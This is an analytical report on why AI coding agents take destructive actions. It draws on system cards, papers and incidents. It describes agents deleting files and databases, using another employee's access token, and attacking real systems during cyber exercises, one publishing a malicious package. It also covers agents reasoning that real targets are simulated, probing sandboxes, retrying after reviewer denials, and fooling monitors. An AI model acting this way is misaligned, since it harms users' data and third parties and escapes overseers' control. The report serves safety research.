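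Both companies have released newer models since. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Anthropic raised its overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and kept the assessment at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later. This assessment doesn't measure how often the models take less severe destructive actions, such as deleting files.

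### What the trends imply about capability error

If capability errors caused most of the behaviour in these tests, stronger models should do steadily better. The results are more mixed.

| Models compared | What the test counts | Change with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Turns at severity 3 in replays | Rose, reportedly from 0.003% to 0.019% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Flags at severity 3 or above in replays | Fell from 0.135% to 0.063% |
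| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Destructive or ineffective runs in synthetic tasks | Fell from 25.0% to 8.2% to 0.8% |
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Destructive next actions in replays | Fell from 40–48% to 18–25% |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Judged destructiveness over up to eight actions | Rose |

A lack of skill does not easily explain the two increases. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model on tests of autonomous work, yet it did more damage than Opus 4.8. On the workplace tasks, Sol also took destructive actions slightly more often than the weaker models in its family. Sol did better than those models on OpenAI's separate test of whether agents overwrite a user's edits, so skill probably helps prevent some kinds of damage.

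Developers change how they train a model at the same time as they make it more capable, so the decreases are not clear evidence that greater capability reduced destructive behaviour. Anthropic also ran the synthetic test on an early version of Mythos Preview, and the final version did better on both kinds of failure. Two versions of one model probably differ less in capability than two generations do, so something else in the later training likely helped. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that an early version asked to stop one evaluation stopped everyone's evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic saw the most severe incidents only in versions from before its most effective training changes.

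A stronger model may also do more in each turn, which gives it more chances to cause damage. If Sol issued twice as many commands per turn as GPT-5.5, its rate per turn would double even if each command were equally safe. That could explain part of a sixfold increase, but hardly all of it. Anthropic's limit of eight actions reduces this problem in the comparison of Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8.

More seriously, these tests are poor at detecting honest mistakes. OpenAI's monitor looks for misalignment in the agent's reasoning. If an agent deletes a home directory because it wrongly believes HOME points to a temporary folder, its reasoning will contain nothing suspicious and the monitor might not flag it. Anthropic's later judge is given the agent's actions without its reasoning, so it can't distinguish a mistaken belief from a willingness to take risks. Errors such as using the wrong path or database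 could therefore have become steadily rarer while overeager behaviour rose and fell. The trends are evidence against capability error as the main cause of overeager deletions, but they provide little evidence about mistakes such as the HOME error.

In some published cases, the agent's reasoning shows that it understood the problem with an action before taking it, which rules out a mistake of fact. In one of Anthropic's simulated audits, Mythos 5 had to submit some code, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's access token, wrote that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway, though nothing was deleted.

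Anthropic also ran experiments, described in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, that strengthened particular patterns in Mythos Preview's internal activity while it worked. Strengthening patterns associated with calm or relaxation made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration, or with a cautious and perfectionist character, had the opposite effect. The model presumably knew just as much about the commands in every condition, so how long it deliberated before acting seems to affect destructive behaviour separately from skill.

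## What changes when instructions or permissions change

Anthropic's experiments on Mythos Preview altered the model's internal activity. A simpler kind of experiment leaves the model unchanged and varies either its instructions or what its commands can reach. Training is the same in both conditions, so it can't by itself explain a difference in results, although it may affect how the model responds to the change.

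### A policy on when to ask

OpenAI tested four models with and without its default confirmation policy, which requires the user's approval for actions such as purchases and certain messages. The tests used its simulated workplace tasks that have a separate score for destructive actions. The table gives the results for two of the models. A misaligned outcome here is a harmful side effect, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

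| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

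(The rate for transactions can exceed the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI counts only the tasks where a transaction was possible.)

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half, even though the tasks were just as ambiguous. Unless Sol began asking about everything, it could evidently recognise many risky actions once its instructions told it to look for them. This counts against capability error as the main cause of the outcomes the policy prevented. The result fits unclear instructions, but it also fits learned carelessness, because a model without the habit of checking should do better when told to check.

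Unauthorised transactions fell by four-fifths but unauthorised messages by only a third, although the policy covers both. Destructive actions fell to zero, but they were already rare, and the agents were doing office tasks rather than running commands on a live server.

Astra barely needed the policy, since its rate without the policy was lower than Sol's rate with it. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, so training may have given Astra the caution that Sol needed instructions for. The two models also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

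### Vague requests

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of vagueness most directly. It covers 69 routine jobs in running and releasing software, such as deleting stale branches or silencing an alert, each requested in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether they placed the job on a contained system or a shared one. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same. The most precise requests named one object, while the vaguest used a phrase like "the old one" that could refer to several.

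The agents worked in containers with approvals turned off. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent had changed the right thing and nothing else.

When the request named its target, agents acted in 70.9% of runs, and 67.9% of those runs were fully correct. With the vaguest targets, agents acted in 59.5% of runs, and only 8.6% of those were fully correct. The share of all runs in which an agent overstepped therefore rose from about 23% to about 54%. Vagueness about the action mattered less, probably because an agent can often infer what to do with an object once it knows which object the user means.

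This is strong evidence that unclear instructions cause wrong actions, but it doesn't explain why the agents guessed instead of asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs in one harness and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-v4, given the same requests, asked in 1.7%. The harness also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source one. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking a more obvious option.

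The amount of damage a mistake could do barely affected whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the prompt described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production system. An agent that weighed the effort of checking against the possible loss should have held back more in the second case. Learned carelessness would produce this result, but so would any other reason for overlooking a cue in the prompt. None of the three models was among the leading ones by late 2026, so the differences between wordings are more informative than the rates.

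Ji and colleagues also present PocketOS as a failure of underspecified instructions, but this explanation is unconvincing. The request may not have told the agent to stay in staging, but nobody had asked it to delete anything.

*Overeager Coding Agents* tested a narrower change, using pairs of requests that were identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user had agreed to. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing rubbish, project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest.

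In 76 such scenarios run in Claude Code, removing the block raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. The effect may be much smaller in general, since the researchers picked these scenarios by hand. When they also varied the files, the style of the request and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. They treat the 17.1-point difference as an upper bound.

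An explicit prohibition had a bigger effect in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, reported in OpenAI's system card. Astra worked on simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The tests measured attacks rather than deletions, and Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated. Still, Mythos 5 responded similarly to an explicit prohibition in the institute's earlier investigation.

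General appeals to caution seem to help less. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer on 300 tasks where the instructions were harmless but the surroundings contained a danger. A general safety prompt gave limited protection. More than half of the tasks involve scams, pop-ups or harmful web content, which are quite different from an agent deleting the wrong folder. But the contrast makes sense, because an agent told to be safe must still work out which action is unsafe.

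### When an instruction disappears

A clear instruction can also fail because the model no longer has it. In the best-known example, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents, deleted emails belonging to an alignment director at Meta. By the usual account, she had told it to wait for her approval, but that instruction was lost when the agent summarised its long history. Hua and colleagues mention only the mistaken deletion, so its cause is less certain than the deletion itself.

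If that account is right, the agent could have deleted the emails without any tendency to ignore her instructions. It could still see that its job included deleting emails, but it could no longer see the condition attached to that job. Anyone who compared her original message with the emptied inbox would still conclude that the agent had disobeyed. The file-system study attributed half of its reports of unfollowed instructions to the same kind of loss, though this was often a user's guess.

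Replaying the session with the lost instruction restored could show why the agent acted without approval. If the agent waits for approval in the replay, the missing instruction was probably the cause.

Information can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something harmful in 73.0% of tasks when it worked alone, and in 92.7% when GPT-5 divided up each task and Sonnet carried out the pieces. Both figures are high partly because a task counted as harmful if any of three attempts went wrong. The researchers found that a single piece of a task often doesn't reveal the purpose of the whole, so the agent carrying it out can't see why it should refuse. Similarly, a subagent told only to delete a folder may not know what the user wanted to keep.

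A limit in the harness applies regardless of what is in the model's context. If the harness had held every deletion for approval, the missing instruction would have mattered only if the owner had approved the deletions without reading them.

### What limits stop and why people remove them

Codex's default sandbox would have protected the home directories that Sol deleted. It also blocks network access, so it would have stopped a web request like the one that destroyed PocketOS's volume. It would not protect unsaved work inside the project, because the agent has to be able to write there.

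An approval step prevents a destructive action only if the person asked rejects it. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Approval prompts and sandboxes both take up users' time. Claude Code's original defaults required approval for every file edit and shell command, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. A sandbox interrupts less but needs more upkeep, because users have to configure it for each new capability. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

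Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. That rule is broader than it looks, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can, including deleting files. Claude Code's auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on.

Manual approval may not be safer than auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier, which could explain part of the difference.

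A model with identical training can take out-of-scope actions far more often in one harness than in another. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Sonnet 4.6 took such actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, with its permission checks off, and in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that stops to ask before continuing. Stopping to ask did not seem to make agents less useful, since those in OpenHands completed slightly more of their tasks. But harnesses also differ in their standing instructions and tools, and the OpenHands figure leaves out runs that timed out, so the approval step probably explains only part of the difference.

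### Automatic review

Both companies have responded to these habits with automatic review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only who approves requests to leave the sandbox. The reviewing agent considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the command. Trębacz and colleagues want this agent to be separate because the main agent is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle.

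The main benefit of using the reviewer instead of manual approval is fewer interruptions. In a snapshot of work inside OpenAI, the coding agent found a safer way to continue after four of the reviewer's seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted somebody 720 times. People might leave the reviewer on if it interrupts them so rarely, which probably matters as much as its accuracy.

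OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test that covered irreversible operations, unintended data transfers and weakened security. Anthropic's check caught 83% of the real overeager actions in its own test, but with only 52 cases the difference could be due to chance. Synthetic cases may also be easier to judge than real ones, where the hard part is often deciding what the user authorised. Neither company presents automatic review as a guarantee. OpenAI's reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so it can't protect a file that the agent already has permission to delete.

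*Running Codex safely* shows a stricter configuration that OpenAI uses for its own staff. It turns on automatic review and permits only the read-only and workspace-writing modes, so staff under it cannot choose full access.

A denial can influence what the agent tries next. In another test, OpenAI started each run just after the reviewer had refused a request. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by resubmitting nearly the same command, and Astra never did. By comparison, Sol looked for a way around barriers such as access-denied errors in 64% of runs. The reviewer's message includes its verdict and an instruction to avoid similar actions, while an access error may give no reason at all. The tasks differed, so the message may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results suggest that a block works better with an explanation, because the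 agent then has an instruction to follow as well as a limit on what it can do.

### Production access without a loss

Most evidence about permissive settings comes from people who lost data, but *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a case with no data loss. Three developers on one team disabled approvals for their coding agents because routine confirmations slowed them down. Their development environments also held credentials that gave access to production databases.

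During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE` on production systems. Each command removed a scratch table that its developer had just made and planned to recreate. A later review of the agents' settings, session records and database logs found that the commands matched the authorised work and destroyed no production data.

These agents had much the same freedom as Replit's agent. They could change a live database, and nothing checked a command before it took effect. Salomon and colleagues point out that the controls couldn't distinguish a scratch table from a critical one. The outcome was harmless because the agents chose the right tables.

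One anonymised case can't show how often this happens, and Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security company, don't offer it as an estimate. Uneventful sessions must be common, because many people routinely run Claude Code with permissions bypassed and would hardly keep doing so if they usually lost data. Collections of incidents leave these sessions out, which makes loose permissions look more dangerous per session than they are.

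Salomon and colleagues still treat the team's setup as a weakness to fix, because a different task could have led to a different command. They recommend read-only access to production by default, temporary extra access when a task needs it, and a separate authorisation before anyone changes the structure of a live table. These limits would have delayed the two harmless commands as well as a harmful one, but that delay is minor compared with the risk of a permanent mistake.

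Permissions determine whether a destructive command does damage, but they don't explain why the agent issued it. An agent that drops a customer table might have misread a name, interpreted a vague request too broadly, or never developed a habit of checking. In all three cases, the same permissions would allow or block the command.

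## Whether agents act as if their surroundings were simulated

An agent could also drop a customer table because it believes the customers aren't real. During reinforcement learning, it may work in thousands of artificial environments with invented users and script-generated data. An agent that assumes these environments are simulated is right every time, so training gives it little reason to learn otherwise. If it still assumes this when deployed at a real company, it may see no reason to be careful.

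An agent that falsely believes its surroundings are simulated may consider what its command will affect and conclude that nobody will be hurt, whereas an agent with a careless habit doesn't consider the effects. The belief also differs from the mistake at PocketOS, where the agent wrongly guessed that one volume belonged to staging but apparently took the company to be real.

### What a warning should change

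The simplest test is to tell the agent that the system is real. If it acted destructively because it believed the system was simulated, it should stop or become much more careful. A careless agent should change less, because it still doesn't know which table its command will affect and doesn't habitually check. Two other possibilities complicate the test. The agent may be reckless, accepting a risk to real systems to finish the task, or its reasoning may be biased, so that it believes in a simulation because the belief lets it continue.

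| Why the agent goes ahead | Likely reasoning before the command | After a clear statement that the system is real |
|---|---|---|
| False belief in a simulation | A claim that the users or data are fake | It stops or takes much more care |
| Habit of not checking | No mention of what the command could hit | Little change, unless the statement names the data at risk |
| Recklessness | A noted risk, which the agent accepts | Little change |
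| Biased reasoning | Weak arguments that the system is fake | It finds another argument, or stops when it runs out of them |

An agent that wrongly believes its surroundings are simulated must also be very confident for skipping a check to make sense. In the earlier worked example, a check carried a loss of 0.02, and an unchecked command on a real system carried an expected loss of 1. If the agent assigns probability *q* to the system being real, skipping the check has an expected loss of *q*, so checking is better whenever *q* is above 2%.

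Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that its environment is simulated, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely on a real system. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:20, which leaves a 17% chance that the system is real. The agent would still think it was probably in a simulation, but checking would be worth about eight times the effort it takes. An agent that skips the check must either be almost certain that the system is simulated or give little weight to the possible loss.

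### Security exercises that reached real systems

The most detailed evidence on such beliefs comes from security testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must find hidden data on a practice network. According to the prompts, the environment had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

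Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July 2026, it said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. At the end of August, Anthropic suggested in a preliminary assessment that the models may have interpreted signs of real internet access to fit this belief. It also named recklessness as a factor and thought the set-up had contributed, partly because one fictional target shared its name with a real website. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

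The four incidents don't all fit one explanation:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, while repeatedly calling its environment a simulation.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a sealed replica, and stopped its attack when it recognised a real company.
- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted a user's account.
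- An early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

The Opus 4.7 case is the most relevant to destructive actions, and belief in a simulation doesn't explain it. When Anthropic's researchers paused the session at various points to question the model, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75%, mistakenly, that it had authorisation.

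Mythos 5 said it believed its surroundings were simulated, but it could read the evidence correctly. Separate copies of the model, shown each result from the session on its own, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% as real. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies hadn't seen the prompt about having no internet access.

Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge a possible real-world impact even as it saw many more signs of a real internet, which is harder to excuse. It acknowledged one in up to 88% of its answers shortly after committing to its plan, but in close to zero by the time it published the package. When it did admit some chance of harm, such as 10%, that estimate, if sincere, was reason enough to stop and check. The researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it switched to being certain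 that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back.

### Making the surroundings look more real

Anthropic also tested the belief directly by replaying the Mythos 5 session. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, the researchers added signs of a real internet, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The share of runs in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

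If the model had acted only when it took the internet to be simulated, and had been as willing as before in those cases, the 45% should have fallen to roughly

$$45\% \times \frac{100 - 88}{100 - 11} \approx 6\%$$

A smaller fall would still have fitted the belief explanation, because saying the internet might be real is weaker than believing it is, but there was almost no fall.

The researchers also tried a blunter statement, adding a line to a command's output that identified the host as live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The belief that its surroundings were simulated apparently had some influence on the model, but the model gave it up only when the evidence was unambiguous.

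The internal research model provides the best support for the belief explanation. When researchers replayed its session from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It always backed off when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did when the statement said the internet was simulated. This is strong evidence that an agent's conclusion about whether its situation is real can control its actions. However, users can't write that conclusion for the agent and can only supply evidence, which it may explain away.

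Opus 4.7 responded more to being denied permission than to evidence that its target was real. A registration record showing that the target was a long-established business barely changed how often the model interacted with it (69% of runs before, 67% after). A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, with nearly all of the remaining interaction read-only, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Telling an agent like this not to change a database would probably work better than telling it that the database is real.

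### The UK replay

In the July incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described earlier, the evaluators had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute in August as unsure at what point the agent understood that its actions were real. The institute published its replay, introduced in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's assessment.

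The replay is a serious problem for the simple belief explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that after about four clarifications that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even 16 clarifications did not stop its attacks.

When asked whether the project's maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave arguments that didn't support its answer. The most common, in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many projects run by humans have one too. All 15 kinds of invalid argument the researchers listed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, because mistakes due to a lack of skill should sometimes favour the opposite conclusion, and less capable Claude models made fewer of these mistakes.

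The position of the warning could explain much of why one line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment when 16 clarifications failed in the UK replay. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, immediately before the model's next decision. The UK researchers put theirs in a summary of earlier work and then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In another of Anthropic's tests, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came last, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. If ordinary agents behave similarly, a warning from the harness just before a deletion should work better than the same words in a file of standing instructions.

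An agent can also carry a false belief forward in a summary of its work. Mythos 5 had called real people "personas" in its summary, and the researchers had to replace such wording before they could run their tests. An agent that guesses some records are sample data could likewise write the guess into its summary and later read it as fact.

Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) also frequently continued attacks in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the others.

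### Where the belief could come from

Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulated. It found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by reasoning that its surroundings weren't real. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved using websites and applications, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model improvised solutions such as resetting other accounts' passwords or data.

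The reasoning became rarer during training, falling from 0.65% to 0.14% of episodes in the affected groups of tasks, so rewards don't seem to have strengthened it overall. But these figures cover only what the model wrote down, and an agent could assume it was in a simulation without writing that.

Among the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, 0.5% involved an argument that the situation wasn't real, while 42.1% involved an argument that the tests wouldn't check something. The second argument is much closer to the refined version of learned carelessness, in which agents protect what the grader checks and neglect the rest. But these models had noticed a constraint and found a reason to ignore it, whereas a careless agent may never notice one.

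Anthropic also tested whether the behaviour extends beyond security work. It set up simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and server operations that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking through its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These tasks are closer to the work in which agents delete databases, but the test didn't vary how real the surroundings looked, and it measured attempts to cross a boundary rather than deletions.

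### How far this applies to ordinary deletions

An agent in a hacking exercise can sensibly suspect a simulation, because most such exercises are simulated. The models in these incidents had also been told to attack something and ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes its test conditions as deliberately permissive. An agent asked to clean up old branches has no comparable reason to think the work is fake. Models do occasionally think so in ordinary work, though. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 0.76% for its internal traffic.

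Experiments on this question are hard to interpret because the replays are themselves simulated. In 89% of the UK institute's 100-scenario test, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and its reasoning in those runs never treated both the systems and the people as real. This fits the belief explanation, but a model that correctly recognises a simulation may do things there that it would not do on a real system. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may also behave better than usual, which would bias the result in the other direction.

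The explanations given for ordinary deletions suggest more mundane mistakes, such as the PocketOS agent's guess about staging or GPT-5.6's confusion over the home directory. An agent could make either mistake without believing that the whole company or computer was simulated. But the agent's reasoning before the command is rarely public, so these cases can't rule out that an agent held that belief without stating it.

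Automatic monitoring might miss an agent's assumption that its environment is simulated, even when the agent states it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A monitor could similarly miss the deletion of customer records if it relied on an agent's description of them as test data, and the developer's published rate of destructive actions would then be too low.

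## What developers have disclosed about training and destructive actions

Developers know which tasks a model practised on and how its behaviour changed during training, but they publish little of this. The most direct statement about destructive actions is a short passage in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made, so it changed the training to make this less common.

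In ordinary use, a developer might ask an agent to rework part of a project while editing another file themselves. The agent finds changes it has no record of making. `git reset --hard` would return the tracked files to a state the agent expects, and `git clean -xfd` would delete every file that git doesn't track. Either command could delete the developer's work.

### Training with a simulated user

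OpenAI added a "user model" to the training environments, meaning a simulated user who interferes with the agent's work. An attempt at a task goes roughly like this:

1. The agent starts on a coding task in the usual way, reading files and changing some of them.
2. During the attempt, the simulated user makes edits that conflict with what the agent is doing.
3. The agent finds the edits and can work around them, build on them or undo them.
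4. If the agent gets through the attempt without reverting the user's changes, it receives a reward for that.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely.

OpenAI doesn't give the size of this reward or explain how it combined with the reward for finishing the task. Even a small reward could matter. Suppose eight attempts all pass the tests, but two of them wipe out the user's edits. If only the tests count, all eight get a reward of 1, and training doesn't favor any of them. If keeping the edits adds 0.5, six attempts get 1.5 and two get 1. Under the group comparison described earlier, the careful attempts then have a normalized score of about +0.58 and the destructive ones about −1.73.

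OpenAI added a separate reward for leaving the user's edits alone, which it would have had little need for if its graders had already protected those edits. This is fairly good evidence for the first claim in the argument for learned carelessness, that graders do not account for data outside the task.

OpenAI's observation gives less support to the rest of the argument, because it compares situations with and without user edits, not two kinds of training. Training could still be the cause. If an agent trains in a container where nobody else is working, any unexpected change is probably its own doing or a side effect of a tool, so undoing it is usually right. The agent could learn to undo unexpected changes and then do the same on a machine where someone else is working.

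But the agent may have undone the user's edits because that was the quickest way to get the program working again. It may also have lost track of which changes were its own, which would be a capability error. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model that OpenAI trained to keep working after its history had been condensed, and an agent relying on a summary could easily mistake the user's edits for its own.

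OpenAI says the simulated user makes edits, but doesn't say whether it also answers questions. If the simulated user doesn't answer them, an agent still gains nothing in training by stopping to ask, which is the problem 1a3orn described.

### Scores on the overwrite test

OpenAI built a test to check whether the new training worked. It measures whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions, and higher scores are better. OpenAI published the scores below at or soon after each model's release.

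| Model | Score | What OpenAI disclosed about the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | A comparison model, apparently from before the simulated user |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | A comparison model, apparently from before the simulated user |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Training with the simulated user |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | The same training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | The same training, plus a prompt about conflicting edits |
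| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | A comparison model |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | Training to undo its own changes while protecting the user's |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | Training to manage without the extra cautious prompting |

The first few scores are weaker evidence of the training's effect than they look. The score rose by 0.04 between the two comparison models and by 0.05 when OpenAI introduced the simulated user, so much of the early improvement seems to have come from something other than the training. The score then barely changed in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which reports using the same training again. OpenAI doesn't state how many cases the test contains. With 100 cases, a difference of 0.05 could easily arise by chance, but with a few thousand it almost certainly wouldn't.

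The largest increase, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. For that model, OpenAI also added an instruction to the command-line version of Codex to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI later confirmed that it had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting of this kind. Some of the increase is therefore probably due to better instructions, and the published scores don't separate their effect from that of training.

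The test also closely resembles the training, since in both, a user's edits appear in the middle of a coding task. A better score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has become more careful in general.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a second test that shows this limit. At the end of a long session, the agent has to undo its own changes and leave the user's alone. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 on the overwrite test, scored only 0.08 on preserving the user's work in this one. GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher, at 0.18, although it had done worse on the overwrite test.

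| Model | Undid its own changes perfectly | Kept the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

OpenAI calls these sessions challenging, so the low numbers don't measure how often the models destroyed work in ordinary use. But they do show that a model can learn to leave a user's edits alone during a task and still destroy them when asked to clean up. OpenAI notes that destructive actions can be particularly common in clean-up and file-reversion tasks, and it trained GPT-5.5 specifically to address this. Most of the improvement over GPT-5.4 was in undoing the agent's own work properly, while the score for preserving the user's work hardly changed.

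If care learned in training is this narrow, agents seem to have learned something like "don't undo edits that appear while you are working" from the simulated user, and can't have learned from it to check before deleting anything.

### What the overwrite test missed in GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI described Sol in its GPT-5.6 card as still strong at avoiding overwrites. Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 on a rerun of the same test. Within a week of the release, users reported wiped home directories.

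The two are consistent. The test places a user's changes in the agent's task environment and checks whether the agent preserves them. The deleted home directories were outside the project, no edit triggered the deletion, and the agent was wrong about a path. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on the overwrite test and still make the HOME error every time it cleaned up a temporary folder.

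OpenAI also gives a combined score, which counts a run only if the agent finishes the task correctly without overwriting anything it shouldn't. This is useful because an agent can avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing.

| Model | No overwrites | No overwrites and a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

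Sol overwrote slightly more than GPT-5.5. If these scores are shares of runs, Sol also finished the task correctly in 53% of the runs in which it was careful, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. The cheaper Terra and Luna did worse than Sol on both measures.

OpenAI also deployed GPT-5.6 differently from its predecessors. It wanted more autonomy and trained the models to avoid overwrites "without relying on extra cautious prompting". It is unclear whether the missing prompts contributed to the deletions. The only one OpenAI has described in any detail concerned conflicting edits. Sol could not have learned what HOME contained from an instruction to ask users before touching their changes. The instruction might still have made Sol a little more hesitant in general, but nobody has published a test of that.

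### Persistence as a suggested cause

Developers want persistence in their models and advertise it. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 as a model that asks for less guidance and "keeps going until it's done". Three months later, OpenAI said it suspected that Sol's higher rate of serious misbehaviour in deployment simulations came partly from Sol being more persistent than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning efforts. These settings let a model think for longer, and OpenAI's staff commonly use them. OpenAI has also observed that the effect can be stronger when the system prompt emphasises persistence.

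The observation about prompts is the better evidence of the two, because a developer can change a prompt without changing the model. However, OpenAI gives no figures for it, and only suspects that reasoning effort plays a role.

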